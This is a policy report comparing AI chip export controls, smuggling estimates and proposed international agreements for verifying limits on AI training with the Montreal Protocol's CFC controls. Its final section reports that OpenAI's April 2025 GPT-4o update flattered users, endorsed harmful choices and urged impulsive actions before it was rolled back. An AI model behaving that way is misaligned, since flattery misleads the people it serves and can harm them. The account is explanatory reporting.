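| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100 percent together | at least 3,333 |
| AI servers in China, 2022 | Nvidia, about 95 percent | about 9,000 |
| AI servers in China, 2025 | Nvidia, 55 percent; Chinese makers, 41 percent together | 3,025 to 4,722 |

The memory score is the lowest that three companies can have, which happens when their shares are equal. For China in 2025, the lower score counts only Nvidia, as if countless tiny companies shared the rest of the market. The higher one treats the Chinese makers as a single company and gives the last 4 percent to another:

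55² + 41² + 4² = 4,722

American CFCs scored just under 3,000 in 1988, and the world market for lead additives scored between 6,600 and 6,800 in 1999. EUV machines and advanced processors are more concentrated than either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a similar comparison with nuclear technology. Each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

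Nvidia has rivals, including AMD, and Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres. But a new designer does little to make the supply chain less concentrated if it depends on the same foundry and memory suppliers.

AI chips have more owners than makers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

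### Huawei and SMIC

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes them. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China. SMIC uses older machines instead and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, and the United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024.

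ASML still sells China the older machines. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. The machines need servicing, so foreign companies keep some influence over Chinese chip factories that are already running.

Huawei has used chips from TSMC as well as SMIC, although American rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Analysts found a TSMC-made chip when they took apart one of Huawei's AI processors in 2024. Foundries must now presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 the United States narrowed the ways to show this for designers it has not approved, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

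### How the American rules changed

The October 2022 rules covered chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions that exchanged data more slowly, which the rules still allowed. The United States restricted those versions a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to meet the new limits.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips around the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. Many of the government's own security experts wanted to prevent these sales. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect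 a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, had to approve the buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the bureau's head pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Mills reports that the department approved one buyer whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist.

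On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling the H200 in China, although the US government still allowed sales case by case. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes a board member, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". Jensen Huang, who had helped arrange the sales, had resigned as chief executive a week earlier and was back in the job by early December.

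### The rules in force in December 2026

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies even if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has bought the chips.

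The rule measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule applies above a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

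The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department believes these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The systems that online shops and social media companies use to make recommendations are also exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

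In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) took the unusual step of saying that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Officials had disagreed about foreign chip sales for months, so the agency was probably distancing itself from a policy it had not wanted.

Server companies, exporters and data centres, along with the few chip makers, now have to find out who their customers are and who owns them. Similarly, the methyl bromide exemptions made the government deal with users as well as the two makers.

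### Tracking chips and the pending bills

No American law yet requires chips to report their location. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date. The software covered about 100,000 chips (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026), half of one percent of Epoch AI's world total.

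One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a computer in a known place and time the reply. Light travels about 186 miles in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time must be less than 93 miles from the computer. Voltgrid News says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two nearby data centres it is in.

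In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to add three bills on chips to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted his support on 3 December. None of the three was law yet:

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; covers remote access |
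| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chip-making machines; gives allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls |

The Chip Security Act could still turn out to be weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. The department would also have a year to impose the requirement.

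Lawmakers have had trouble learning what is technically possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and supports the bill, so his account may be one-sided. CFC makers likewise knew more than governments did about possible substitutes.

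### How many restricted chips reached China

Nvidia still sells China less advanced chips, which brought in $2.4 billion in its latest quarter. Until the November rule, Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips located in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began to examine this trade in the summer, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. Renting moves no hardware across a border, so customs records do not show how much computing power China obtained this way.

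Other chips entered China illegally. At a Senate hearing in December, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the research company SemiAnalysis, estimates that China has received enough restricted Nvidia chips to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.5 million H100s, or 750,000 newer chips that draw twice as much power. Both numbers are large compared with the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China in total. Either many of the smuggled chips are among those with unknown owners, or the SemiAnalysis estimate is too high.

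Public trade statistics provide some of the evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some gap is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan.

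These figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight AI chips, that would be about 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips. The public figures support only part of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, which may also include chips from earlier years and other routes. The rest depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

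Nothing like the air measurements that revealed the hidden CFC-11 can show where chips are running.

The prosecutions made public so far involve much smaller amounts. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, about 1.5 percent of the $11 billion. Mills mentions a larger case involving $2 billion of alleged smuggling. Since 2024, American officials have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). They suspect that some of its chips went to China. Johnson puts the company's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion.

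Smuggled AI chips, like much of the smuggled CFC-12, leave the factory legally. But smugglers had to keep bringing in CFC-12 because old cars leaked it, while one shipment of AI chips stays useful for years.

The events of late November suggest that controls work faster when they act through the maker. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries in the new rule. The server makers Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and banks suspended loans for related projects. Operators of data centres with Chinese tenants began trying to sell their chips. It is too early to tell whether smugglers will find other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of diverted chips is the United States, where Chinese companies can also build data centres and use them from abroad.

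### China's countermeasures

China has responded partly with export controls of its own. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chip makers use. China produces most of the world's supply of both. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, so Nvidia lost sales because of Chinese policy as well as American rules.

When Congress took up the three chip bills in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In October, China's commerce ministry published draft controls on exports of some AI technologies, including technology for large computing clusters. The controls would limit what foreigners can get from China but would not give China any more chips.

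### Do controls slow China or help it replace Nvidia?

Supporters of the controls want to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, and the smuggling is evidence that chips are scarce in China. Companies would have little reason to pay middlemen or rent data centres abroad if Huawei could sell them enough chips of similar quality. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones, a short lag after four years of controls. But nobody knows how long the lag would have been if Chinese companies could have bought all the chips they wanted.

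Huang has long argued against giving up the Chinese market. In April 2026 he said that conceding it "is a disservice to our country". Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but the argument does not depend on his motives. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have a strong reason to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing better chips.

Chinese makers had 41 percent of their home market in 2025, three years after Nvidia alone had about 95 percent. That seems to support him, but a share can rise without any growth in output. Suppose Nvidia sold 95 of every 100 servers, Chinese makers 4 and others 1. If controls cut Nvidia's sales to 5 and nobody else's sales changed, the Chinese share would rise to 40 percent. Chinese output probably grew, because demand for AI chips was rising quickly, but the shares do not show by how much. They also leave out chip quality and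 may miss smuggled chips.

Both sides can be right, because the effects come at different times. A ban on sales reduces the supply of chips at once, while a new chip industry takes years to build. The controls may therefore gain the United States some time but lead to a stronger competitor later. The value of that time depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers can improve without EUV machines and on what governments do in the meantime.

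### Control of the makers

Officials can easily find the companies that make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for them today, because it would have to be too large and complex. Output is also easier to count than it was for CFCs, since a few factories and packaging plants handle every advanced chip and can number each one. The chips are harder to track once they are sold.

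Nvidia and Micron are directly subject to American law. The United States also claims authority over many foreign-made chips whose production depends on American technology, which gives it influence over TSMC. But ASML answers to the Dutch government, and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, which also makes chip-making machines, answers to Japan's. The MATCH Act's deadline for allies reflects Washington's need for their help, which it also needed with CFCs. These governments can influence Huawei and SMIC only through the machines and parts the two companies still buy abroad.

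AI chip makers are much harder to replace than the makers of CFC-11, which small plants could produce from bulk chemicals. ASML is the only company that has sold an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine.

From the early 1980s, shrinking demand kept newcomers out of the American TEL market. AI chips are extremely hard to make, but demand for them is growing and the Chinese government wants domestic suppliers to succeed. Export controls leave demand in China in place and remove those suppliers' strongest competitor.

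Customers can also help a new manufacturer, as the oil refiner Amoco did when Nalco began making lead additives. Chinese AI companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have good reason to do the same for Huawei. Huawei has government support, and it can run its factories openly because its work is legal in China. This makes it a greater threat to an American regulator than a secret plant would be.

Even if all sales stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working. A refinery that lost its supply of TEL ran out in weeks or months, but an AI chip can run for years, and its owner can use it to train one model after another. Chips eventually fail, and newer ones do more work for the same electricity. In the meantime, any government that wanted to control the use of existing chips would have to deal with the companies that own them.

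## Proposals to enforce an international AI agreement through chips

American export controls limit who can buy AI chips. Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would also limit how owners use the chips. Like the Montreal Protocol, these plans rely on a small number of manufacturers and a common unit of measurement. But inspectors would have to track each chip for years after its sale, whereas the EPA could enforce CFC limits mostly at factories and ports. No government has adopted any of the plans.

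### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. They fear superintelligence would cause human extinction and think nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

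The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. The council could later admit other countries. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, which would give other countries a reason to join. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is a special case because China claims it as territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of nuclear inspections, where Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a separate arrangement.

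The main limit applies to training, the process that produces a new model, and counts the arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover even training runs a third that size. People could keep using existing models but could not train them much further.

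EPA's quota capped CFC production. The draft agreement would similarly let the council limit the number of AI chips made each year, but would not require it to. Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue because the same chip can run a permitted model or train a banned one. EPA did not face this problem, since a kilogram of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it.

### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

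The Montreal Protocol adds up different chemicals by weighting each for the damage it does to ozone. The draft adds up different chips by speed. One H100-equivalent is the speed of Nvidia's H100, or 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored building:

limit = 16 × 989 = 15,824 trillion operations a second

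A server with eight H100s performs 7,912 trillion operations a second, well below the limit. Three such servers in one building perform 23,736 trillion, so their owner would have to register them. The owner would still have to register them after moving one to another building if all three worked on the same job, because they would count as one cluster under the draft.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The 16-chip threshold is also consistent with the training limits. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies has a much higher threshold, about 760 H100s.

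### Finding and registering the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and send the technical body a register of their locations and, where possible, the chips' serial numbers. The country would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move them to larger sites, but could keep using them remotely.

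Officials would look for chip clusters by searching sales records, electricity data and satellite images, and by interviewing the technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues expect to have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. By their estimate, finding the rest could take two years, well past the 120-day deadline.

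Large sites are much easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe software that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site in its test sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A large site needs cooling towers or big water chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

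Satellites can therefore miss a cluster of 10,000 H100s, more than 600 times the draft's limit. Such a cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government trying to hide a site might conceal an even larger one.

A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval would have to be unanimous, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. This is a serious weakness, because they are the two countries best able to cheat. Both would still have their own intelligence services and full access to the technical body's data.

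### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield proposes regulating the most advanced AI instead of halting it. Developers would notify their governments before any training run above 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the level at which the draft's ban begins, and might later need permission. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common safety standards, check that countries followed them and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

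A chip registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Companies would then record every transfer, so the last holder on record would be responsible for a missing chip. Auditors would check random samples, which should be enough to catch large-scale diversion because training an advanced model takes so many chips.

Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. That would make it easier to set up but leave out the country with the strongest rival developers. The plan, written in 2024, would also have built on American reporting rules that the government revoked in January 2025, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Belfield considered smuggling relatively insignificant, but Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers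 took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

### What each check could show

Ansari rates how close various hardware checks are to practical use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also consider what inspectors could do without new technology. Together with the November 2025 draft, these studies suggest the following picture:

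| Check | What it measures | How mature it is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory monitoring | Chips and memory produced | Possible now, with access | Chips already sold |
| Chip registry | Who has each chip, and where | Possible now for new chips | Chips that nobody declared |
| Data-centre inspections | Chips on site | Possible now, with access | Sites unknown to inspectors |
| Electricity monitoring | A site's power use | Ready for large sites | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
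| Location signals | A chip's distance from known computers | In limited use, but not secure against governments | Chips that are offline or altered |
| Workload classification | Patterns typical of training | Ready where owners cooperate | Training that the owner disguises |
| On-chip metering | Operations performed | Years away | Older chips without a meter |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes inspecting existing chip factories, watching for new ones and controlling the machines they need. If a factory had to close, satellite images and electricity data could confirm that it stayed shut.

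Workload classification detects AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who try to evade detection.

A meter on the chip would count operations directly, and some designs would stop the chip once it used up its allowance. The H100 already has counters, but its maker designed them to find faults, and owners can access them through the chip's software. A safer design adds a second processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Ansari cites a slower estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years for widespread use.

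The checks an international agreement needs most are therefore the least developed. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector can count chips, install cameras and see whether a machine is switched off.

### The CFC controls compared

The EPA required CFC makers to keep daily records of their output. Chip factories could keep equally good records, but these would show only how many chips existed, and inspectors would also need to know what the chips were used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs all its work and inspectors rerun samples of it to check the logs. The owner has to show that any unexplained computing time is not enough for a banned training run.

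On the draft's assumptions, 10²⁴ operations take about 281,000 hours of H100 time. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 70 percent of them, 216,000 remain, too few for a banned run. But training can continue into the next month, when the unexplained total would reach 432,000, enough for one. Unlike EPA's yearly CFC figures, which started again from zero each January, the unexplained hours would accumulate from month to month.

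Raw-material checks carry over better to AI chips. EPA could compare the carbon tetrachloride a plant used with the CFC-12 it reported, and inspectors could compare the high-bandwidth memory shipped with the chips registered. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory. If memory makers shipped 80 million gigabytes for H100s, enough for a million chips, but the registry showed only 900,000 new ones, inspectors would ask where the other 8 million gigabytes went. Some would have gone into faulty chips, and other chip designs use different amounts of memory, so inspectors would need figures for each design.

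Both the draft and Belfield's plan would ban members from selling advanced AI chips to non-members, since few countries can make them. The Montreal Protocol instead banned imports from non-parties, because many countries could have built a CFC factory and the ban limited what such a factory could sell. The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment. Even members would need the council's unanimous approval to buy it, because a country could join, build an industry and then leave. If China stayed out, as Belfield expected, the ban would closely resemble today's export controls.

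The Multilateral Fund paid China $150 million to end CFC production. Under the draft agreement, governments could likewise buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to monitored sites. At 2025 prices, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion, though used ones should be cheaper. The draft also raises the possibility of paying researchers to do other work, citing a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not help other countries build weapons.

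### What could take the place of air measurements

Scientists discovered the hidden CFC-11 by measuring the air, but AI training leaves no such trace. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so do steelworks, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres, and the heat soon fades.

Satellites are the best alternative for finding large sites, since they need no permission from the country they observe. Epoch AI used satellite images and public records to locate sites holding only 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites and governments have far better search tools.

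Another possibility is to subtract the chips that officials can account for from the total produced:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips registered − chips destroyed

Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar calculation from Epoch AI's count of chips and their owners. They think further work could leave about a million chips unexplained, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Even 1 percent of those chips, if they were H100s in one place, could exceed the draft's training limit in little more than a day. The calculation also relies on company records, which someone could falsify.

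People may be the best source of information about small hidden sites. The draft would protect whistleblowers, cancel confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and offer them asylum. But a secret project might employ only a few loyal people, so a lack of whistleblowers would prove little. Nothing proposed so far would expose violations as well as the air measurements did for CFCs.

### Objections and replies

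The millions of chips already in use make an agreement harder to enforce. A simpler agreement might monitor only new production, since new chips will eventually far outnumber existing ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon outperform them. But this matters less to a government that wants to train one forbidden model in secret than to a company competing for customers. Destroying the existing chips would solve the problem, but it would also prevent them from doing permitted work. Scher and colleagues think monitoring makes destruction unnecessary.

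Better training methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now requires a banned run of just over 10²⁴ operations would need only about 10²² in a little over four years, a run the draft allows with little or no oversight.

They propose restricting research into more efficient training as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by one of the draft's lead authors, lists 28 possible ways to enforce such a ban, including search warrants, whistleblowers and reviews of training code. Some of these methods are not ready, and research leaves far less physical evidence than chip production. By the draft's estimate, the leading AI companies had about 5,000 researchers in 2025, few enough to interview many of them. But AI models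 now do a growing share of that research, so officials would also have to monitor what existing models were working on, which the draft acknowledges is much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

Developers can also spread training across many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would each escape registration, but if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week. Under the draft they would count as one illegal cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that they were connected, so Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for data centres. They also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. This would make joint training inefficient while still allowing the chips to be used to answer users' questions, but it would work only on chips that inspectors knew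 about.

Armed forces are unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors into their computer rooms. The draft would allow more automated checks and fewer visits at sensitive sites. It cites a 1987 missile treaty that let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain factories, and x-ray some of them, without entering the factories. But Scher and colleagues accept that outside measurements alone would not show what chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, using equipment that does not require both sides to trust the same processor. The method does not address undeclared clusters, which a secret military project would be most likely to use.

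A government could also abuse these powers. It would know where the chips were and who worked on AI, and might be able to switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk but consider the alternative worse, because superintelligence could give a handful of people unmatched power. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal authority, international oversight and public reporting. Their comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely without an agreement. For anyone who doubts that, the surveillance is a definite harm with an uncertain benefit. The CFC rules required factory and customs records, but no comparable monitoring of researchers' careers.

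The greatest obstacle is that the United States and China have not agreed to anything of this kind. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

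Scher and colleagues expected an agreement to develop from such small steps. Their plan starts with joint statements and communication channels, then moves to sharing information about data centres, and only later to binding limits. The recent talks are at the start of this sequence.

Even a signed agreement might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work. But computing power in the model doubles every six months, even during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six months. Its rival would have less time to notice and respond, and would need to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this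 to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts. But they suggest that limiting chip production could matter more than the draft implies by making it optional. If fewer new chips came into use during a pause, a country that broke the agreement would take longer to catch up, and the other country would have more time to stop it.

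## Frontier AI developers: what a few companies can undo

An agreement to control AI chips would have to track millions of them, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models. Most of these frontier AI developers keep their models on computers they own or rent and give customers access over the internet. This lets a developer withdraw a model from every user in about a day, which no CFC maker could do with its product. A developer loses this ability if it publishes a model for others to download.

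### Who trains frontier models

In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Beyond those three companies, the count depends on how one defines a frontier developer. In its review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. A lawsuit filed in November 2026 to halt frontier development names five American companies: the same three, Meta, and SpaceX's AI division, which makes the chatbot Grok. In 2024, Belfield thought governments could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

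A larger group of developers makes open-weight models. They publish each model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy, alter and run it. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Epoch AI averaged the gap on its general index, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

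| Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka: Amazon's Ergo, same date | 177 days |
| Epoch AI: average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry: cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*: public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*: private tests | 8–10 months |

The larger gap on private tests may mean that some developers tune their models to public tests. A regulator would care more about the lag in a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, than about the average lag.

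### The comparison with the Montreal Protocol

People who want limits on AI often point to the Montreal Protocol. In a discussion that Tom Dlal started on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2024, one commenter objected that ozone had been an "exceptionally easy" problem because the industry was heavily concentrated, had very few plants, and could easily adopt substitutes. Another commenter replied that AI was concentrated too, with a handful of frontier labs in one country, and that pausing them for a while would not be very hard. The second commenter did not claim that a pause was a good idea or that it would make AI safe.

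The ozone problem looked harder at the time than the first commenter suggests. DuPont's early substitutes were too toxic or too expensive to sell, and as late as 1988 its chairman told senators that deep cuts were unnecessary. But once workable substitutes existed, they did the same work as CFCs. The only substitute for a frontier model is another model, so users would lose more from a ban on frontier models than they did from the CFC ban.

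The second commenter's claim is modest, and the part about pausing seems right. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. The American government has legal authority over all five companies in the lawsuit, and their data centres are hard to hide.

A pause in one country would have only a brief effect, though. If American developers stopped and everyone else continued at their usual pace, open-weight models would match the best models from before the pause in about four months, going by Epoch AI's figure for their average lag. They might take longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American methods. The EPA faced the same problem with CFCs in 1987.

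A limit on AI models would also be cruder than a limit on tonnes of CFCs. The same model can find a security hole for a programmer who will fix it or for a thief, so a government that counts models learns little about how much harm they do.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

In three cases a company limited or withdrew a hosted AI product after it had begun to cause harm.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. People posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting someone who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company thought a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed. Some of its own testers had felt something was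 slightly off, but the other results looked good and OpenAI released the update.

Two days later OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Hundreds of millions of people stopped using the faulty model without doing anything. The older version could still be too agreeable, and restoring it could not undo decisions users had already made on bad advice.

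Customers can also resist a withdrawal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people protested that the company restored the old model for paying users within days.

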